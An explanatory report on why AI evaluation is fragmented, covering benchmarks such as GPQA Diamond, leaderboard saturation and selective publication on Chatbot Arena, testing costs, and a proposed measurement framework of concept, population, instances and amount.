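# Why AI evaluation is fragmented and what a shared standard for valid measurement would need

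## What an AI evaluation is and what is said to be wrong

An AI evaluation is any organised procedure for finding out what an AI system can do, what risks it poses or what effects it has. Developers run first-party evaluations on their own systems, while testers independent of the developer run third-party evaluations. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that people use test scores in release decisions, marketing material, purchasing guidelines and debates about public policy.

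The most familiar instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items (single questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. Usage of "benchmark" and "evaluation" varies, even among officials. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks, but notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

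### One question, from prompt to published score

GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Many evaluators run only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the manual page for a public library of ready-made tests, includes a question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell the two states apart: (A) 10⁻⁴, (B) 10⁻¹¹, (C) 10⁻⁸ or (D) 10⁻⁹ electronvolts.

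A short-lived state has an uncertain energy. The uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds, divided by the lifetime. That gives about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds, and a tenth of that for the longer-lived one. The levels can be distinguished only if the gap between them is larger than the uncertainty, so the right answer is A, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, the only option large enough.

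A harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. The model is the trained network that turns input text into output text. The harness first puts the question into a prompt template, which in the Inspect Evals version tells the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and one of the four letters. It then sends the prompt, usually over the internet to a company that hosts the model, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The harness searches the plain-text reply for a letter in the expected place, compares it with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. A model that reaches the correct answer, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, but phrases its reply oddly can still get a 0. Programmers adjust the search pattern to catch such replies. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* discusses this and many other small choices.

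The metric is the rule for combining the 198 item scores, each a one or a zero, into a single result. For GPQA it is accuracy, the share of items that the model got right. In December 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals ran the set once on each of three models. GPT-5.1 got 129 questions right, for a published average of 0.652. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.929, against a human expert baseline of 0.697. The averages don't show that the GPT-5.1 run took two minutes and the Gemini run seventy. That difference suggests very different amounts of reasoning before each answer, though slow servers could also explain it.

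As of September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a third-party results table, was 95.45 percent. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated: the leading models' scores are too close together near the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Some evaluators publish more detail than the average score. For the runs it does itself, Epoch AI publishes a log with every exchange and the score for each answer.

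Testing an AI agent takes more setup than giving a model a quiz, because an agent works through many steps. It may open files, run code, read the error message and try again. The program that gives a model those tools, along with memory and a loop of repeated steps, is called the scaffold. Evaluators also adjust prompts, tools and settings to bring out the ability they want to measure, which is called elicitation. When there is no answer key, as with an essay or a piece of advice, they often use a second language model, called a model judge, to grade the answers.

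### The main kinds of evaluation

GPQA is an automated benchmark, meaning that software scores the answers. A human preference ranking uses people's judgments instead of an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started, users see replies from anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the models' ranking. The ranking measures which replies people prefer, which may not be the correct ones.

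In red teaming, people attack a system to make it break its rules. In ARIA, a pilot programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), testers had to get a chatbot to reveal the endings of television series, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). An agent task gives the model a job instead of a question. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems, and the model's code has to pass a suite of tests.

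A human uplift study measures how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each ran one on biological threats. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants had only the internet, while others also had a generative AI system. RAND subtitled its report "A Red-Team Approach", so a study's label may not show what kind of study it is. Official guidance on uplift studies is very new. NIST opened a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on November 24, 2026. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", which an executive order requires US agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

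Finally, a field study looks at what happens when people use a system in realistic conditions. In the ARIA pilot, testers planned a meal or a trip to suit their own preferences and then filled in a questionnaire.

One kind of evaluation cannot stand in for another. NIST tested a single meal-planning chatbot with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing, and scored its risk on a scale up to 10. The chatbot scored 6.30 with the scripted prompts, 3.39 with red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The script produced a worse score than red teaming, which most people would not have expected, apparently because its requests were hard to meet. It asked for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, a coeliac patient and someone with a nut allergy.

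### Reliability, validity, reproducibility and comparability

Suppose someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and reads 70.2, 70.1 and 70.2 kilograms. The scale is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. But it may still be wrong, because a slipped spring could make it show 73 kilograms every time.

A test can be reliable without being valid. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the stated concept. Suppose the scale is perfect, and its owner takes the number as a measure of fitness. The readings are consistent and correct as weights, but a rower and someone who never exercises can both weigh 70 kilograms, so the evidence for reading weight as fitness is poor. A better scale would not fix this, because the fault is in the interpretation.

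A weighing is reproducible if someone else can follow the owner's written procedure (barefoot, before breakfast, on a hard floor, with this make of scale) and get the same result. Two readings are comparable if the difference between them reflects a difference in what was measured. If one friend weighs in barefoot on tiles and another in boots and a winter coat, we can learn little about their bodies from a gap of three kilograms.

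The analogy is limited because benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract things indirectly and without a definite unit (*The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). A manufacturer can check a scale against a known weight, but no equivalent standard exists for reasoning. This need not make measurement hopeless. Weidinger and colleagues note that early thermometers disagreed with one another, and that scientists learned a good deal about temperature by calibrating them.

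GPQA Diamond illustrates the difficulty. Inspect Evals files the test under "Knowledge", while Vals AI says the same questions require deep reasoning. A model might answer the quantum question correctly by deriving the blur from the lifetimes, recalling a similar exercise, noticing that one option is far larger than the rest, or recalling the question from its training data, and it would score 1 in every case.

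Even the word "validity" has different meanings in different documents. NIST's ARIA report defines it as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. Validity in this sense is a property of the chatbot, whereas most critics of benchmarks use the word to describe a property of the test.

### The complaint

In April 2024 Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, called AI measurement "a tangle of sloppy tests, apples-to-oranges comparisons and self-serving hype". The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted his piece on AI's "measurement problem" as *The next wave*. Roose wrote that nobody really knew how smart ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude were, and that AI companies, unlike makers of cars or drugs, did not have to submit their products for testing before release. The most important benchmark at the time was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding),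 some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from abstract algebra to law. Researchers told Roose that companies ran it slightly differently, so scores might not be directly comparable. Questions and answers could also leak into training data, and such tests measured only a small part of what a system could do.

A few months later, The Markup published *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) and reported in the rest of the headline that experts thought the tests were close to meaningless. Google's chief executive had announced that a version of Gemini scored 90.0 percent on MMLU and called it the first model to outperform human experts on that test. Mark Zuckerberg was soon citing a score of around 82 for Meta's Llama.

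Researchers took up Roose's phrase. Dow and colleagues quote it to argue that evaluators have few principles for designing their tests. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use it to describe what happens when engineers try to measure abstract concepts without the methods social scientists developed for the purpose. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, call current practice "disparate-seeming and ad hoc" and cite Roose in support. The three papers share several authors, so they are better read as one group's view than as three independent ones.

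The complaint has persisted even though the tests that prompted it have fallen out of use. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, dated January 30, 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". It published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, to help develop them.

### Inconsistent practice and unclear meaning

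These criticisms mix two problems. The first is that evaluators use different methods, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable. The second is that evaluators often cannot say what their scores mean. Roose's remark about how companies administer MMLU concerns the first problem. The remark about leaked questions concerns the second, because a score that rests on memorised answers is a poor measure of ability. A test can have both problems, but they need different remedies.

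GPQA Diamond shows the difference between inconsistent testing methods and disagreement about what a test measures. Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries and found four different prompts. Two of the prompts tell the model to think step by step, and the libraries' default temperatures range from 0 to 1. The effect on scores seems small. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for one open model, the averages ran from 74 to 80 percent, a spread that chance alone could produce with only 198 questions. Developers' own scores on the test also matched those from independent runs. Agent tasks are more sensitive to setup. Different evaluators get much the same number on GPQA Diamond but still describe it as a test of different things. If every laboratory adopted the same prompt, temperature and harness, the scores would line up a little better, but evaluators would still disagree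 about whether the test measures knowledge or reasoning.

Not every difference in practice is a fault. Dow and colleagues compare the RAND and OpenAI studies of biological threats with a third evaluation, by Google DeepMind, in which staff worked with experts to write adversarial prompts, sent each one once and looked at how often the model produced problematic output. The RAND and OpenAI studies came closer to testing whether AI makes an attack easier for people who could not otherwise manage it. Google DeepMind's evaluation showed more directly what the model does, without the noise from differences between human participants. Using one design for all three would have left out one of those questions. The International Network makes a similar distinction for automated tests. It says evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but may need to prompt models differently when they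 want to find out what each can do at its best.

Unclear meaning has to be dealt with earlier, when someone decides what the test is for. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept they were testing or did not define it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that without a precise account of the concept, it is hard to tell a failed measurement from a disagreement about words. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that evaluators specify the concept, the population, the instances and the amount they want to measure.

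Shared testing practices would still help indirectly. One way to find out what a benchmark measures is to check whether its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same thing, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* does for 56 benchmarks. This check requires item-level scores from many models on many tests, which are much easier to pool when evaluators have run the tests in the same way.

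## Why evaluators work in different ways

### Communities with different aims

Psychologists, economists, security specialists and software engineers have joined AI researchers in testing AI systems, and each group has brought its own methods and vocabulary. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers to map these approaches. It labelled each paper on eleven dimensions covering the evaluation's goals (such as performance or safety), its methods (such as whether the tasks stay fixed or adapt to earlier answers) and its culture (who runs the test and why). It then measured how different any two papers were by the share of their combined labels that they did not have in common, and mapped similar papers close together. The clusters on the map corresponded to six paradigms, or ways of doing evaluation.

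| Paradigm | Main question | Typical method | A good result | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | Which system performs better? | Fixed tasks, an answer key, average scores | A fair ranking under constant conditions | 72 |
| Evals | Can the system do harm? | Adversarial probing, judged by people | A concrete failure that the developer can fix | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | What underlying ability explains the scores? | Specially designed tasks and a statistical model | An estimate of ability that holds for other tasks | 15 |
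| Exploratory | Why does the system behave this way? | Custom tasks that isolate one hypothesis | Evidence for or against the hypothesis | 18 |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system? | Trials with human participants | A measured difference in outcomes or costs | 4 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Within what limits is the system dependable? | Formal definitions and extreme conditions | A bound on bad behaviour | 10 |

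A few papers are counted twice because they fit two paradigms. The papers were chosen for variety, so the counts don't reliably show how common each approach is. The people who chose the papers also assigned the paradigms, so the map shows that their scheme is coherent, but other researchers might have divided the field into four or nine parts.

Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts. It scores 99.9 percent on a benchmark. A red team treats the one bad answer as its main finding, while an engineer who has to guarantee that such answers never occur must fail the system. All three assessments are correct. More trouble arises when a red team finds nothing, because it has not shown that the system is safe, but a reader used to benchmarks may think it has.

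The communities also use the same words for different things. Developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, while a company considering the system uses the phrase to mean tests of whether it can automate particular jobs. Burden and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks. Developers of general-purpose models often combine benchmarks with safety evals, but the survey found other combinations uncommon.

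### Tests that wear out

Evaluators in the same community can still produce results that can't be compared, because they keep changing tests. One reason is saturation, which led Vals AI to retire GPQA Diamond. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how widespread saturation is. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others from widely cited papers. After dropping those with unclear scoring, images or outdated leaderboards, and filling some gaps, they had 60.

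They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that any model has reached. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the gap that chance alone could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and n is the number of items, then:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
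- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more.

Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of the n in the standard formula for the error of an average, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. For a test of 198 items on which the best model scores 95 percent and the fifth-best 92, the index is 0.90 with √n, which they class as very high, but 0.23 with n, which they class as low. When they switched to n as a check, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are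 saturated.

The team tested six hypotheses about why benchmarks saturate. Age and size were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the factors. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those older than five, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than open-ended ones. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

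If a valid test is saturated, meaning that every leading model does nearly everything on it correctly, the models have mastered the task and it makes sense to move on. But the old scores can then no longer be compared with the new ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) ran into this problem. Indian models have their strongest published results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for either test. This is most likely because the tests had become too easy, but a developer may also leave out a test to save money or to present its model in a better light, and readers can't tell from a missing score which reason applies.

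Even a test that keeps its name can change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", revised the index on June 16, 2026. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 64.9 on the earlier version, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. On the new version, Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 55. Both scores fell by about five points because the test had changed, so someone comparing Fable 5's new score with GPT-5.5's old one would have wrongly concluded that the models were tied.

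### What developers choose to publish

Developers run many tests and decide which results the public sees. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

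The Arena leaderboard let developers enter unreleased models under false names, see how they did, and publish nothing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 10 such variants from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, and it took second place. That model differed from the one people could download. In a statement that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog and dated to April (Willison, 2025), Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry to please human voters.

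Picking the best of several variants' scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, such as who voted and what they asked, so the highest score usually belongs to a lucky variant. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 50 about 2.2. The inflation therefore depends almost entirely on how widely the scores vary.

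The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had simply assumed a spread and that the simulation had nothing to do with real Arena data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of decided contests, and an 11-point lead means winning fewer than 52 percent.

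The operators' figure seems to account only for luck. Variants can also differ in how much voters like them, and LMArena thinks a good test should help a developer find its best model. But a developer that can try 27 models on the leaderboard's own voters will find one that suits those voters, and a rival that enters a single model has no such chance. LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they studied. This could reflect unequal access, or academic laboratories may have had fewer models to test.

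The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores still gains an advantage from the noise.

Private testing also gives developers data, because they see what Arena's users ask. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. To measure the effect of this data, the team varied its share of a model's training mix. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that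 ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

Some of the rules have since changed. An intermediate version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked scores as provisional if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the April 30, 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model tested before release has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. Arena also lists retired models and logs changes in method. These steps address lucky scores, but developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model, so Arena has not adopted the paper's first recommendation, to publish every score permanently.

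Arena has also become a large business. It began selling evaluations to model developers and other companies in September 2025, and by June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*). The Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) put Arena's valuation in October at $3.1 billion. Some of the companies that Arena ranks are now potential customers. Neither report indicates that this has affected the rankings, but the overlap gives outsiders a reason to want the underlying votes.

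It is harder to say how far selective publication distorts scores in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities from two sets of benchmarks, one that laboratories had probably optimized for and one that they had not. If developers were gaming the first set, their models should look stronger on it, but the comparison found no statistically significant sign of this. The method needs one benchmark to anchor the scale, and that benchmark cannot belong to both sets, so the method could not measure the effect directly. The result is evidence against large, widespread inflation of published scores, but it does not rule out smaller effects or individual cases like Meta's.

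### Who pays for testing

Evaluators also have different budgets. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) traces how costs have grown. In 2022, running a commercial model through HELM, a Stanford suite of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926. Researchers then found they could get nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. Savings are much harder to find when evaluating agents, because each task takes many steps. The best methods that preserve the ranking reduce computing by a factor of two to 3.5.

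Current prices for agent tests vary widely:

- A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $225 in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), and several hundred dollars with the leading models in *EarlyEval* (2026). Developers may need dozens of runs while they are building an agent.
- The median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under shared conditions, is about $800, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).
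- PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. The model judge accounts for $1,320 of that.

These prices cover only one run, and agents' results vary from run to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. Hugging Face calculates that repeating every test for a total of eight runs, to measure how consistent the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

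Tight budgets lead evaluators to run different tests under the same name. One team runs all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and another runs a fifth of them for $41 to $80. Evaluators must also decide how much reasoning to pay for. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings, and the highest used 11 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model produces and the customer pays for) as the lowest. The score rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, so an evaluator who could afford only the lowest would have reported 58.

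Sharing results would reduce these bills. A developer pays for a set of tests, a university group repeats some of them, an auditor reruns them on the versions it cares about, and a journalist may pay for a spot check. Most of them publish only a single accuracy figure, which the next team cannot build on. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a public-goods problem. People benefit from a public good whether or not they helped to pay for it, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to provide it. A laboratory that converts its logs to a common format does the work itself, while the savings go mostly to others, including its competitors.

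Batzner and colleagues found 31 different formats among the results they collected, and conservatively estimated that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They assert the public-goods explanation without testing it, and they have a stake in it because they run a shared repository. The article on Hugging Face promotes the same repository, so it is not independent support.

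Still, the explanation fits what has been built so far. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pays for Inspect, the software that runs Inspect Evals, and volunteers contribute to the Inspect Evals repository. Arena earns money from evaluation by selling detailed results to customers, including the developers it ranks. In each case, those who provided the money or labour had a reason to do so other than their share of the general benefit.

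### Which differences are worth keeping

One argument against a shared standard is that a young field needs variety, and that adopting a standard too early would entrench today's mistakes. Early thermometers also disagreed, but scientists learned from them through calibration. Disagreement between two AI tests is useful only if someone can find out what the testers did differently.

A practical way to sort the differences is by whether an evaluator who learned of one would have a reason to keep it. For many of them, the evaluator would. Burden and colleagues compare the maker of a self-driving car, who needs firm guarantees, with someone deploying a classifier for pictures of pets, who can rely on average accuracy on typical photographs. Making both use the same method would leave one of them with the wrong evidence. Evaluators also have reason to replace a saturated test, or to run only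 a fifth of an expensive one if they disclose it. Private testing helps a developer choose a model, but it becomes a problem when the developer publishes the winning score without the number of attempts behind it.

Other differences help nobody. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The calculation adds up the model's prediction errors, divides by the length of the text and takes the exponential. Some programs measure length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same errors by the model Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 with tokens and 8.79 with words. Both methods are useful, but papers often call either result just "perplexity", so a reader could easily mistake the gap for a difference between models.

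Some discrepancies are unintentional. Batzner and colleagues reran several HELM benchmarks, including one that tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same item. They used the same recipe as the official run but got an entirely different set of questions. The cause was a change in row order somewhere in the data-processing software.

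## A proposed common framework: concept, population, instances and amount

Evaluators with different aims can run different tests, but they need a common way to state what they measured. Chouldechova and colleagues propose one. They took the phrase "shared standard" and much of the framework's structure from political science, where scholars have long argued about how to measure things like democracy.

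### Four levels between an idea and a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, set out to write a standard that would serve both researchers who work with numbers and those who study a few cases in depth. The existing vocabulary was not much help. They found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity", from "face" to "nomological". Their own scheme has four levels:

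- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word such as "democracy".
- The systematized concept is the particular meaning that a researcher adopts, usually in an explicit definition.
- The scoring procedure, which Adcock and Collier call an indicator, is a rule for giving each case a score or a category.
- The scores are the results for particular cases, such as countries.

A measurement can go wrong between any two neighbouring levels. Suppose a researcher defines democracy as competitive elections plus civil liberties. Critics may object that this leaves out social equality, which many people consider part of democracy. The researcher may then score each country by whether opposition parties took part in the last election, which ignores civil liberties. And a research assistant may misread an election record and give a country the wrong score.

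Adcock and Collier would count the missing liberties and the misread record as measurement problems, and the complaint about equality as a dispute about the concept, which scholars should argue about separately. Their example is Mexico before 2000, when the party that had long dominated the country lost the presidency. Someone who doubts that Mexico deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy may think that the scale measures its own definition badly, or may dislike the definition. More facts about Mexican elections can settle only the first objection.

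Researchers also use scores to revise the definition of a concept. Some Central and South American countries held fairly free elections while their armies kept control of whole areas of policy. These countries counted as democracies under a definition based on electoral procedure, which seemed wrong to many scholars. They added to the definition the condition that the elected government must have real power to govern.

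A measurement procedure that works in one setting may fail in another. One study of political participation in five countries used party membership as its measure, except in the United States, where joining a party means something different. There the researchers looked at involvement in election campaigns instead, which made the countries easier to compare.

### From a loose idea straight to a test

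Wallach and colleagues apply these levels to AI. They argue that machine-learning researchers often move from the background concept to the scoring procedure with little or no explicit definition in between.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms. Both rely on crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, who have to use their own understanding of the word. They may disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Readers therefore can't tell which idea of stereotyping the final score reflects.

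Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning have a similar problem. The MATH paper discusses problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper discusses what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Some tests check only the answer, while others also check the steps. A model that reaches the right answer through a faulty argument would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, though both are presented as measures of mathematical reasoning.

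A missing definition can also matter in court. Regurgitation, in which a model repeats passages from its training data, is central to several copyright and privacy disputes. To measure it, an evaluator has to decide how long a repeated passage must be to count. Wallach and colleagues ask whether 30 tokens are enough, or 50. If a model copied hundreds of 40-token passages, all of them would count under the 30-token threshold but none under the 50-token one. The evaluator must also decide whether to count translations and text that only a determined attacker could extract.

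Wallach and colleagues show how to fill in the missing level, using text that demeans social groups as an example. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then adopt a general definition and draw on linguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can point to in a text, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in a response is the total number of times these patterns occur in it.

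They design the scoring procedure only after that. They have to choose the annotators (the people who label the responses), write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find where the guidelines are unclear. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost the least but may need more training.

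A definition this explicit is easier to criticise. For instance, simple addition gives a response with two mild comparisons a higher score than a response with one vicious comparison, and someone who finds this wrong can propose weights. If the evaluator had instead asked crowdworkers to rate how demeaning each response was, each worker would have mentally weighed the number and severity of comparisons in their own way.

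Explicit definitions also help when human annotators and an automatic classifier disagree about the same responses. If both used the same list of patterns, at least one of them is making mistakes.

Wallach and colleagues use "validity" more broadly than Adcock and Collier. They consider it a validity problem when a definition omits an important part of the background concept. People who object to a definition can therefore raise their objections within the technical discussion. But this broader use also makes validity harder to establish, because people may never agree on what a word like "reasoning" covers.

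Wallach and colleagues respond to objections they have heard in conversation. One is that existing tests more or less work and everyone uses them. They reply that more or less working is no longer good enough when so many people use the systems. Another objection is that some people already check their procedures against labelled data. They reply that this is only one narrow kind of check, and that the labels may be poor measures themselves. A third is that adopting the framework would be a lot of work. They agree, but add that any other way of changing current practice would be too.

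### Adding population, instances and amount

Someone with a precise definition of stereotyping still has to decide whose conversations to examine, what to show the annotators and what number to report. Adcock and Collier's levels cover only the concept. Wallach and colleagues explain that social scientists often start from existing cases, whereas people who test AI systems usually have to create or collect theirs.

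Chouldechova and colleagues write every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". To test an AI tutor's mathematical reasoning, for example, an evaluator could measure its average (amount) performance (concept) on standardized questions (instances) from the maths section of South Korea's college entrance exam (population).

Each of the four elements then goes through the same three processes. Systematization turns a loose idea into an explicit definition, operationalization turns the definition into a procedure, and application carries the procedure out. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine that answers questions in conversation. Red teaming has shown that ChatSearch can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how big the problem is. Its task is to measure the prevalence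 of stereotyping in ChatSearch's responses to typical users. The details in this grid are illustrative:

| Element | Systematization | Operationalization | Application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | A list of the patterns and social groups that count as stereotyping | Guidelines for annotators, with examples and counterexamples | A label for each response |
| Population | All responses to ordinary users in the United States in one month | A plan for drawing a random sample from that month's logs | The responses drawn |
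| Instances | One response, read together with the user's query | A format that shows annotators both texts | The records the annotators read |
| Amount | The share of responses in the population that stereotype | A formula that estimates this share from the labels | An estimated percentage |

The choice recorded in the row for instances can change the labels. For example, "Yes, most of them are" is harmless if the user asked whether the local museums are free, but it is a stereotype if the user asked whether people from some country are lazy. An annotator who sees only the response can't tell which it is.

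In the row for amounts, Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the target quantity from the estimator, two things evaluators often confuse. The target quantity is a number that describes the whole population, and the team will never observe it directly. The estimator is the formula used to estimate that number from the labels. Once the team has stated the target, it can check whether a formula tends to give estimates that are too high or too low, and use standard statistical methods to correct that bias.

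Evaluators can revise any part of the grid based on what they find in another. If the estimates vary too much, evaluators may change the sampling plan or rewrite the annotator guidelines. If annotators keep disagreeing about true generalisations, evaluators may have to revisit their definition of stereotyping.

### ChatSearch with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.4 percent of ChatSearch's responses to typical users really contain stereotypes. The annotators catch 80 percent of these and also wrongly flag 1 percent of the clean responses. If they label 100,000 responses, the results should look like this:

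| | Stereotyping | Clean | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 320 | 996 | 1,316 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 98,604 | 98,684 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

The annotators flag about 1.3 percent of the responses, more than three times the true rate. They rarely flag a clean response, but clean responses are so common that three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

The team can correct for this if it knows how often the annotators err, for instance because experts have carefully relabelled some of the responses. Write p for the true prevalence, s for the share of stereotyping responses that the annotators catch, and f for the share of clean responses that they wrongly flag. Then:

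- flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f
- p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)
- p = (0.01316 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.004

This recovers the true figure of 0.4 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The result depends heavily on f. If the team believed its annotators wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of clean responses instead of 1 percent, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.15 percent. If it believed 0.8 percent, it would estimate 0.65 percent. At 1.4 percent the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, so the team would at least know something was wrong. When the thing measured is rare, checking the annotators may be a better use of money than labelling more responses.

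If the team instead samples from the red-teaming sessions, in which testers provoked stereotypes 20 percent of the time, the annotators would flag 16.8 percent of responses. Correcting for their errors gives 20 percent, which is right for red teaming but 50 times the rate in typical use. The formula corrects for annotator errors, but not for sampling from a different population.

A mixed sample is easier to correct. If the team recorded which queries came from testers and which from ordinary users, it could estimate the rate for each group and weight the groups by their share of real traffic. This is impossible with a sample made up entirely of hostile queries, because there are no ordinary responses to weight.

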